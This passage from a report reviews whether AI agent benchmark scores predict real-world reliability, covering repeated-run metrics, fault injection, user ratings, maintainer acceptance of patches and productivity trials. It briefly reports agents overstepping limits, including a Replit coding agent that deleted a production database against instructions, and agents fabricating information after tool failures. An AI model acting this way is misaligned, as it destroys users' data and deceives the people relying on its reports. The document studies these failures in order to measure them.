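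## Controlled experiments: repeating, rephrasing and disrupting the same tasks

Researchers can reproduce some production conditions without deploying an agent. They run a benchmark's tasks several times, reword them or make the tools fail, and compare the results with the original score. Since the tasks stay the same, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Most of these experiments use newer benchmarks than HELM, BIG-bench, MT-Bench and AgentBench, but they examine a weakness the four share with nearly every other test. Their main scores are averages, and agents with the same average can behave very differently from one run to the next.

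### Counting successes over several tries

Most benchmark scores estimate *pass@1*, the chance that an agent completes a task in one try. Two other measures cover k tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every try at a task, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

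pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. A customer asking for a refund gets only one answer, and the shop needs the next customer with the same problem to get the same answer. Tau-bench, which tests agents with simulated airline and shop customers, introduced pass^k for this kind of work.

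Suppose two refund agents both have a pass@1 of 90%. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of request. Agent B always succeeds on nine out of ten kinds of request and always fails on the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The consistency score in the last row is (2p - 1)² averaged over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 when all its runs end the same way and 0 when half succeed. Agent A gets (2 × 0.9 - 1)² = 0.64. Agent B gets 1 even on the requests it always fails, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent usually succeeds.

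The shop would probably still prefer agent B, because it could find out which requests B fails and send those to a human, whereas agent A could fail on any request. But if the shop could always tell when an attempt had failed, it would do better with agent A, because a second or third try would nearly always succeed.

### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

The broadest experiment of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The tasks were GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks left after an earlier check for errors. On each benchmark, all models used the same scaffold.

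The team ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, injected tool faults and altered data formats, so that a flight time of "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The rewordings don't always preserve the task's difficulty. For example, one sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one of its rewordings names Paris.

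The twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | The share of its accuracy that an agent keeps under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident on tasks it gets right (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
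| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. They left safety out because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

The final version of the paper corrects a mistake in the outcome part of the consistency score. The original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs counted the same as an even split. The corrected formula is (2p - 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and it gives four successes in five a score of 0.36. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2 instead of 0, because some of its tasks would come out the same way four or five times by luck.

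Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

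Accuracy and reliability scores need to be compared with care because their scales behave differently. On the team's public leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the leaders, because it fails so regularly. The lowest outcome consistency score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time. An inaccurate agent can also get a perfect robustness score if stress doesn't make it worse. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high reliability scores, which leaves later models less room to improve on reliability than on accuracy.

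The remaining inconsistency matters. The best outcome consistency on the leaderboard is 0.87. An agent run five times on each task would get that score if one run had a different outcome from the other four on a fifth of the tasks, and all five runs agreed on the remaining tasks.

Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. But on tau-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the tasks they had got right, so a shop couldn't rely on it to decide which cases to pass to a human. The most common rule violation on tau-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the one a shop would fear most.

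Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have exposed, before release, the weaknesses behind several real incidents. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The argument is plausible, but the team matched each incident to a metric afterwards and did not test the agents involved, so they have not shown that the tests would have predicted the incidents.

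### How closely reliability follows accuracy

The 15 agents on Princeton's public tracker rank in much the same order by accuracy as by overall reliability, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. This counts in favour of ordinary benchmark scores, because if accuracy already ranks agents by reliability, a company that only wants the better agent loses little by ignoring the other metrics.

Part of the agreement comes from the scoring formula. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (confidence - outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 on each success and 0.81 on each failure. It scores 0.83 if it succeeds on 80% of tasks, 0.59 if it succeeds on 50% and 0.35 if it succeeds on 20%, although its confidence is equally uninformative in all three cases. If it always reported its true success rate, it would score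 0.84 whether it succeeded on 80% or 20% of tasks. The Brier score therefore follows accuracy mainly when agents are overconfident, and the Princeton team found severe overconfidence in all 15 agents on tau-bench.

On the tracker, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.57 for consistency and 0.50 for robustness. The average of consistency and robustness alone has a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy. With 15 agents, a correlation that strong is unlikely to be chance, so accuracy gives some indication of how an agent behaves when someone repeats or disrupts its tasks. Accuracy is less informative about the best agents. Among the six most accurate, its correlation with overall reliability is only about 0.3, though six agents are too few for a firm conclusion. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability, and the most reliable ranks fourth for accuracy.

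### Visible and silent tool failures

The tracker's results also suggest that tool failure is not the main thing benchmarks leave out. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the testers injected faults. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, with agents keeping between 76% and 96%.

The fault test was milder than it sounds, however. The fault-injection software selects 20% of tool calls but retries each of them up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would see no faults in about four runs out of five. Good production scaffolds also retry failed calls, so this isn't unrealistic, but the high scores are partly due to the retries.

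About 90% of the injected faults were also obvious, such as timeouts and error messages. None involved an old value that still looked valid, a fault Pandey called silent tool degradation.

Newer experiments suggest that agents handle silent faults much worse than open failures. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows, already in use on an industrial platform, up to a chosen step. At that step they gave the agent the correct result, an open failure or a plausible wrong value, then let it continue freely. Every agent therefore met the same error at the same point, which doesn't happen when testers inject faults at random. Across ten recent models, the wrong values cut success to roughly half its normal level and were consistently harder to handle than open failures.

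Zhang and colleagues found that many agents didn't notice the bad value, some noticed but didn't fetch it again, and others fetched the right value but failed to carry it through to the answer. A checker that prompted agents to look for errors made them notice and refetch more often, but improved final success only slightly.

The test excludes stale values because an agent with no earlier record and no date on the data cannot recognise them. If the refund agent reads an old delivery date, a better model might not help. The shop would have to make its scaffold attach a time to each value or compare it with a second source.

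An agent's response to a failure can be worse than the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from tool failures only 19% to 68% of the time, and they confidently invented information in 6% to 26% of the runs with faults. Partial data led to invention most often, in up to 38% of runs, whereas agents that were refused access usually admitted that they couldn't get the information. A shop could deal with an admitted failure, but it might not discover an invented delivery date until a customer complained.

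Scaffolds can catch some of these faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests SilentGuard, a guard that checks tool results against simple rules, such as that delivered and undelivered orders should add up to the total. With faults in 25% of cases, SilentGuard answered 67% of tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without a guard, about a quarter of answers were wrong. The shop would have to decide whether that accuracy is worth sending a third of its requests to humans.

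### Rewording and faults together

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repetition, rewording and tool faults in one experiment. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks whether each run leaves the simulated system in the right state. Gupta tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has the model review its own failures.

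Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with heavier rewording, which added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves partway through. With that many runs, the drop is probably real, although all the runs come from the same 20 tasks.

The evidence for Gupta's other findings is much weaker. Gupta reports that rate limits, where a service refuses calls after receiving too many, did more damage than other faults, but agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits alone and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. The finding that agents handled rewording better with the simpler scaffold depends on 72 successes against 69. Stale data appeared only as a small part of the mixture, so its effect is unknown.

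Gupta also offers a rule for level prediction, which is to expect 70% to 80% in production when a benchmark score is 90%. No production data supports the rule. The largest fall in Gupta's experiment was from 96.9% to 84.0%, with rewording and faults combined. A proportional fall would take 90% to 78%. The Princeton results suggest that no fixed discount would suit every agent. An agent that keeps 96% of its accuracy under rewording would go from 90% to 86%, while one that keeps 76% would go to 68%.

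### Easy questions, asked many times

These experiments did not use the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. As in HELM and BIG-bench, the models had no tools and no environment to act in.

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and estimated pass^4 from those runs. If a model gets five of the six right, only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs are all correct, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Family pass^4 is stricter because the model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each.

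| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is much like agent B. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so on nearly every question it is either right every time or wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is closer to agent A, with a 31-point gap between the two measures.

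Small differences in pass@1 became large ones when the models had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on pass@1 and by 29 on family pass^4. But the order of the models hardly changed, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.995 between the two measures across all 18 models. Some agreement is inevitable, since both measures come from the same runs. A company could still have used the single-try scores to pick the most consistent of these models, but not to estimate accurately how often it would get through 16 questions without a mistake.

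The error rates don't carry over to ordinary work because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in earlier trials, which makes the test harder than a random set of easy questions. A single human tester also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

In the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A shop that tested only one wording of each kind of refund request would therefore miss many such weak spots. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, so an agent that has to judge from a customer's photograph whether a kettle is cracked may make similar mistakes.

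Settings also affect scores. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%, so a score reported without the effort setting could have come from either level.

### The same model in different scaffolds

More reasoning doesn't always help agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The comparison was part of an experiment with 21,730 runs that varied models, scaffolds and benchmarks. That larger experiment directly tests the effect of the scaffold, which none of the four benchmarks varies.

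Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold using the same model. They won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, and 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing scientific results. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. This is a practical problem for companies that use leaderboards, because the top score may depend on a scaffold that does only that benchmark's kind of work.

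The best scaffold also depended on the model. On live websites, Claude models did better in Browser-Use, a scaffold that automates a web browser, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Ge and colleagues' formula for an agent's chance of success can't represent this, because it adds the scaffold's ability to the model's, which makes the same scaffold best for every model. If two models have similar scores, changing the scaffold could reverse their order, and a single score per model would then rank them wrongly for one of the scaffolds.

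Costs varied even more. GPT-5 in SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored within two percentage points of each other on the same web tasks, but the first cost $171 to run and the second $1,577.

The logs suggest that agents can recover from visible tool failures. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run, including the successful ones, contained at least one failed tool call. But some failures were due more to the test than to the agent. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The team also found that some providers replace the model offered under a given name without notice, so a company may not get the model that was tested.

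### The frequency of faults

A laboratory test can measure how much a fault lowers an agent's performance, but the testers choose how often the fault occurs. Gupta's medium setting introduced faults in 17.5% of tool calls, and Rabanser and colleagues used a rate of 20% before retries. Neither number is an estimate of how often any company's tools fail.

Which agent looks better can depend on the choice. Suppose agent C settles 90% of refund requests when its tools work and 45% when one silently returns a wrong value, while agent D settles 88% and 70%.

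| Requests with a silent fault | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 81.0% | 84.4% |

C and D perform equally well when about 7.4% of requests involve a fault. C would score higher on an ordinary benchmark and D on a stress test with a high fault rate, so the shop can't tell which agent suits it better until it knows how often its own tools return wrong data. Some researchers avoid choosing a fault rate by using real services. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes one such benchmark, MCP-Atlas, in which agents encounter the rate limits and format mismatches of production servers, though not the shop's own.

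A failure under simulated stress is more informative than a success. If the refund agent invents a delivery date whenever the tracking service is down in a test, it will probably do the same in production. If it passes, it has only handled the faults the testers thought of. Real customers may also adapt to the agent, for example by telling each other which story gets a refund, but simulated customers don't.

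## Studies with real users: benchmark gains compared with ratings, accepted work and outcomes

Real users leave out details, change their minds, give up early and judge the result by their own standards. Some studies compare benchmark scores with these users' *preferences*, such as star ratings or choices between two answers. Others compare the scores with *acceptance* (whether the person responsible would use the work as it stands), task success or the time a task takes.

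Most of this evidence comes from programming, where many people already use agents and researchers can check what happens to the code. None of the studies compares scores on HELM, MT-Bench or AgentBench with its users' results, and only one includes BBH.

### Star ratings for a deployed agent

OpenHands is an open-source programming agent that people can use through a website. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) changed one part of this agent at a time and measured how users reacted. Their data cover more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, who mostly fixed bugs or wrote programs from scratch. Each time the agent finished a request, users could rate it from one to five stars in the chat window.

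The website randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent. Two of the tests varied only the model. The earlier test compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and the later compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks of programming and related work, but user satisfaction was 7.8% lower with GPT-5, or about a third of a star. A company that chose between the two by benchmark score would probably have picked the model its users liked less. The paper's appendix estimates the drop at 7.5% from the ratings alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 13.6%, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

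Users rated only about 5% of sessions, which left 1,747 rated sessions across all the tests. To get more from the unrated ones, Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent sent code to the project's shared repository. They then estimated average satisfaction with each version of the agent as:

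average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions - average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 - 4.0) = 4.0. The weight λ is larger when the predictions follow the real ratings closely.

The paper reports that this narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average, which is hard to reconcile with predictions that had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings. Predictions with a correlation of r can shrink an interval to √(1 - r²) of its width at best, so a correlation of 0.29 could narrow it by only about 4%. The predictions may have been much better in these tests than they were overall. Or the model may have been predicting ratings it had already seen in training, in which case the reported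 intervals would be too narrow.

The GPT-5 result doesn't depend on the predictions, but some of the paper's other findings do. In the ratings alone, moving from Claude 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 raised satisfaction by 3.9%, with an interval from -4.0% to 11.8%, so the improvement could be due to chance. Showing users the agent's plan, which is a scaffold change, raised satisfaction by 5.3% (-0.3% to 10.9%). That is more than the newer Claude model did, although the paper concludes that the choice of model matters more to users than changes to the scaffold.

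Missing ratings could also bias the comparison between GPT-5 and Claude. Random assignment makes the two groups of sessions comparable, but people decided whether to leave a rating after seeing the agent work. If annoyed GPT-5 users often left without rating, the true gap is larger than the measured one. The average for both models is too low if annoyed users were the most likely to rate, and the measured gap could then be too large or too small. Rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones but were similar in most other respects.

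Users pushed code to the shared repository in 61% of rated sessions with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 45% of those with GPT-5. Pushing code is closer to accepting the work than a star rating is. Users also sent GPT-5 fewer messages, an average of 13.5 compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they often gave up early.

Fewer messages could also mean that GPT-5 needed less correction. A language model that searched users' messages for signs of trouble flagged misunderstood requests in 18% of GPT-5 sessions and 28% of Claude sessions, and incomplete work in 35% and 46%. GPT-5 may have made fewer of these mistakes, or fewer may have been detected because its users wrote fewer messages. The ratings therefore show that users were less satisfied with GPT-5, but not that its code was worse. High reasoning effort can make a model slow, and users may have given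 lower ratings because of the wait.

The study also had three strong language models read whole sessions and predict the user's satisfaction rating. Their predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.14 to 0.23. OpenAI's o3 rarely predicted five stars, although users gave 4.07 on average. Human raters usually agree with GPT-4 about which MT-Bench answer is better, but that agreement apparently doesn't extend to predicting how satisfied a user was after a long session with an agent.

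### One reversal and seven kinds of task

Chen and colleagues also examined whether larger benchmark gains came with larger gains in ratings. They sorted the rated sessions into seven kinds of task and matched each with a benchmark of similar work, such as SWE-bench for fixing issues in an existing project and GAIA for research. The table shows how much the newer model in each pair gained or lost.

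| Task | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: benchmark | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | 22.8% | 24.2% | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Fixing automated build checks | -4.4% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Fixing issues in a project | 12.4% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | 9.7% | 14.1% | 15.8% | -6.1% |
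| Research | 0.0% | 11.6% | 14.6% | -7.8% |
| Administrative tasks | 2.3% | 4.1% | -0.8% | -4.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | -5.5% | 0.6% | 19.0% | -17.9% |

For the two Claude models, the paper reports a correlation of 0.66 between benchmark gains and rating gains, which is moderate. For Claude 4 and GPT-5, it reports a correlation of -0.18 in its table and -0.11 in its text, and uses the term "anti-correlation" in its abstract. But the seven pairs of numbers in the last two columns have a correlation of about +0.30.

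None of these figures is strong evidence. Without the row on build checks, the +0.30 becomes -0.35, so the sign of the relationship depends on one kind of task. Even the 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about -0.2 to 0.9, because it too comes from seven points, and some of those points may be based on as few as 35 ratings.

The randomised comparison is much better evidence, because it uses all the rated sessions in the test and doesn't depend on how anyone sorted them. But it shows a reversal for only one pair of models. A company would also want to know how often such reversals happen, and that requires users to compare many models.

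### Ten models in the code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten models by the choices of 1,642 programmers doing their own work. The programmers installed a free add-on for their code editor, which suggested two ways to continue the code as they typed, each from a different model. They could accept either suggestion or ignore both. Over three months they made 11,604 choices.

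The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the models' rankings on three static coding benchmarks (Spearman correlations of 0.10, -0.15 and -0.10). It correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on visitors' votes, at 0.48 for the general ranking and 0.62 for the coding one. Chi and colleagues conclude that human votes probably reflect something that static benchmarks don't measure.

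That may well be right, but ten models are too few to show it reliably. A correlation of 0.10 among ten models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly -0.6 to 0.7, which includes the 0.62 found for Chatbot Arena. Five of the ten models were also about equally popular with users, so their order is partly luck, and the narrow range lowers any correlation with it.

Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. Static coding benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained, interview-style problems, while most of these users needed a few lines to fit between existing lines. Chat models had so much trouble with this that Chi and colleagues told each model to repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repeated part automatically. On an existing set of fill-in problems, this raised the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.1% to 73.0% and that of Llama 3.1 70B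 from 7.4% to 49%. The user ranking therefore depends partly on the software around the models, and a less careful add-on might have put a different model first.

A choice in Copilot Arena mainly measures preference. The accepted code goes into the user's file, but the median choice took seven seconds, which is too short to test anything. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) let people run both models' programs before voting, because people often misjudge code they have only read. Most language-model judges also matched the human votes better when given the results of running the code. Neither study concerns agents, since the models wrote code on request and took no actions of their own.

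### Real requests graded by tests

Much of the same team turned programmers' requests into a benchmark that measures task success instead of preference. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,672 edits that 458 users requested and accepted in their editors. The requests are much terser than those in most benchmarks. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style", and others just pasted in an error message. Five programmers used the surrounding code to work out what each user had wanted, and wrote tests for it. They produced 109 problems, then translated them into the other languages in the set to make 540.

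Across the models that the leaderboards had in common, success on these problems was only weakly related to other scores:

| Compared with | Models in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding exercises) | 17 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding ranking | 30 | 0.11 |

Chatbot Arena's coding ranking best predicted which completions users chose in Copilot Arena, but here it was the worst predictor of whether a model did what users asked. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies cover different models and kinds of request. It is consistent with people voting partly on qualities other than whether the code works.

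Claude Sonnet 4 came first of 40 models on EDIT-Bench with 64.8%, and no other model passed 60%. GPT-5 also finished behind it among OpenHands users. That result is less likely to have been only a matter of taste, because EDIT-Bench doesn't use ratings and GPT-5 made simple mistakes, such as indenting code incorrectly, in the failures that Chi and colleagues inspected. Real requests may be short and vague in ways that suited Claude better.

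The score still depends on what the editor sends to the model. When the prompt marked the user's highlighted code, GLM-4.6 had a success rate of 56.5% and tied for second place among seven leading models. GLM-4.6 fell to 44.8% and came last when the prompt also gave the cursor position.

EDIT-Bench measures success on real requests, but it is a fixed test. It excludes trivial and stylistic requests and includes only those that could be checked with tests, so it doesn't represent everything users asked for. Each problem is also a single edit to one file, which is closer to HELM's question-and-answer format than to an agent's work.

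### A strong correlation from four models

Standard benchmarks look far more useful in the one study that includes BBH. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with human judgements of four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. HELM also uses several of the other benchmarks, such as MMLU and OpenBookQA, but the study did not include HELM's own combined scores, MT-Bench or AgentBench.

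The team paid 2,104 people to compare each Llama model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparisons covered 11,291 single questions and 2,081 longer conversations, on topics such as how to make minestrone or politely ask a neighbour to move a car. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with these preferences. Three BBH tasks (sorting words, reasoning about coloured objects and logical deduction) were among the best predictors.

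The weakness of these correlations is that they come from only four models, which differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models of one family are usually better at most things, so any benchmark that rewards general ability will rank these four much as people do, even if it has nothing to do with what people want from a chatbot. The correlations are little help to a company with the harder problem of choosing between models of similar strength from different developers.

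Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human scores using data from the other three, and most of the predictions came close. But they had about 150 benchmark scores per model and only three models to learn from, so many different formulas would fit those three perfectly. A forecast based on model size alone might have done as well. The team warned against reading too much into the result.

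The paper's analysis of the full set of correlations has a similar problem. It reports as a finding that three underlying dimensions account for all of them, but three dimensions are always enough when only four models are compared.

The exceptions matter more for the refund shop. On prompts designed to draw out harmful or dishonest replies, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings from people. More capable models may be easier to talk into misbehaving, or the safety prompts may have been poor tests. Either way, the study gives no reason to expect agents with higher benchmark scores to be harder to deceive.

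### Patches that pass the tests

A patch that passes a benchmark's tests may still be unfit to use. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examines this problem in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept into the main version.

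Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A patch succeeds on SWE-bench Verified if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether an agent or a person had written it.

Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of those, so METR divided each agent's approval rate by 68%. An agent with 34% approval, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Adjusted approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have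 been merged.

This is direct evidence against using SWE-bench Verified to predict the level of an agent's performance. In all three projects, the benchmark overstated how much of the agents' work the maintainers would accept. The evidence against using it to predict how models rank is weaker, because newer models generally did better by both measures, and METR says people can still use benchmarks to compare models.

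The tests missed some differences among the best models, though. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues, which is practically a tie. But the maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which covers problems the tests don't check for, such as long-winded code and ignoring a project's conventions.

The study comes close to measuring what a software company would want to know, which is whether maintainers would accept agents' work, but the acceptance was hypothetical. The maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The agents had only one attempt each, whereas the humans had usually revised their patches after comments from reviewers. An agent that could respond to complaints about style would probably get more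 of its work accepted.

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives a better idea of how much work such patches still need. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate new tests, and three had missing or incorrect documentation. The staff estimated that fixing such a patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for a whole task.

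The maintainers' results look much better than this, partly because METR told them to ignore missing tests and gave them much smaller changes. The original human solutions to their issues changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

In the small study, every patch that failed the tests had a fault in its main function, compared with only one of the four that passed. But problems with documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests were about as common in both groups. Test scores therefore helped predict broken code but were almost no help in predicting unfinished code. Similarly, an agent at the refund shop could always send the right amount of money but leave notes that nobody else can follow.

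### Time saved and time people think they saved

If agents' patches need a lot of repair, using them may not save any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested whether AI tools save time. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects where they had worked for five years on average, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent mode, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

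Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models of that period could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so few people expected a slowdown. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted AI would cut the time by nearly 40%, and the programmers had predicted 24%. After the trial, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

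This mistake is a reason for caution about the preference studies. Experienced programmers can believe that a tool sped them up when it slowed them down, so a five-star rating doesn't prove that an agent helped. The trial tested only experts on code they knew well, in projects with high standards, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI would slow down other people. It also measured people who had AI tools available, not agents working alone.

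METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined. With AI, the returning programmers needed 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger than its estimates.

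Top scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen to between 70% and 75% by August 2025, so the benchmark and the time savings seem to have moved in the same direction. This modestly supports the idea that large benchmark gains show up in use. But the scores could not be used to calculate the time saved, or even to predict in early 2025 that AI would slow these experts down. The trials also compared work with and without AI, rather than one model with another, so they can't show whether the benchmark ranks models correctly.

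### A good model with a poor result

The programmers in these studies were mostly skilled at their work. Members of the public may have more trouble getting good results from a capable model, as Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford found in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source.

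When given the situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The trial measured task success, but in invented medical scenarios. The models were chatbots with no tools, so the trial concerns agents only indirectly. Still, it isolates the user's role, which HELM and BIG-bench leave out. Their questions contain all the information the model needs, and the model's answer goes straight to the grader. In the trial, a person had to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. Similarly, a customer who wants a refund for a kettle has to explain what went wrong, and may not think to mention that it arrived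 cracked.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how badly people would do with the models. The simulated patients' failure to predict this is more troubling for companies that deploy agents, because tau-bench also uses language models to play customers. If those simulated customers explain themselves better than real ones, a refund agent's score on such a test will be too high.

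## Forecasts made before release and checked against live traffic

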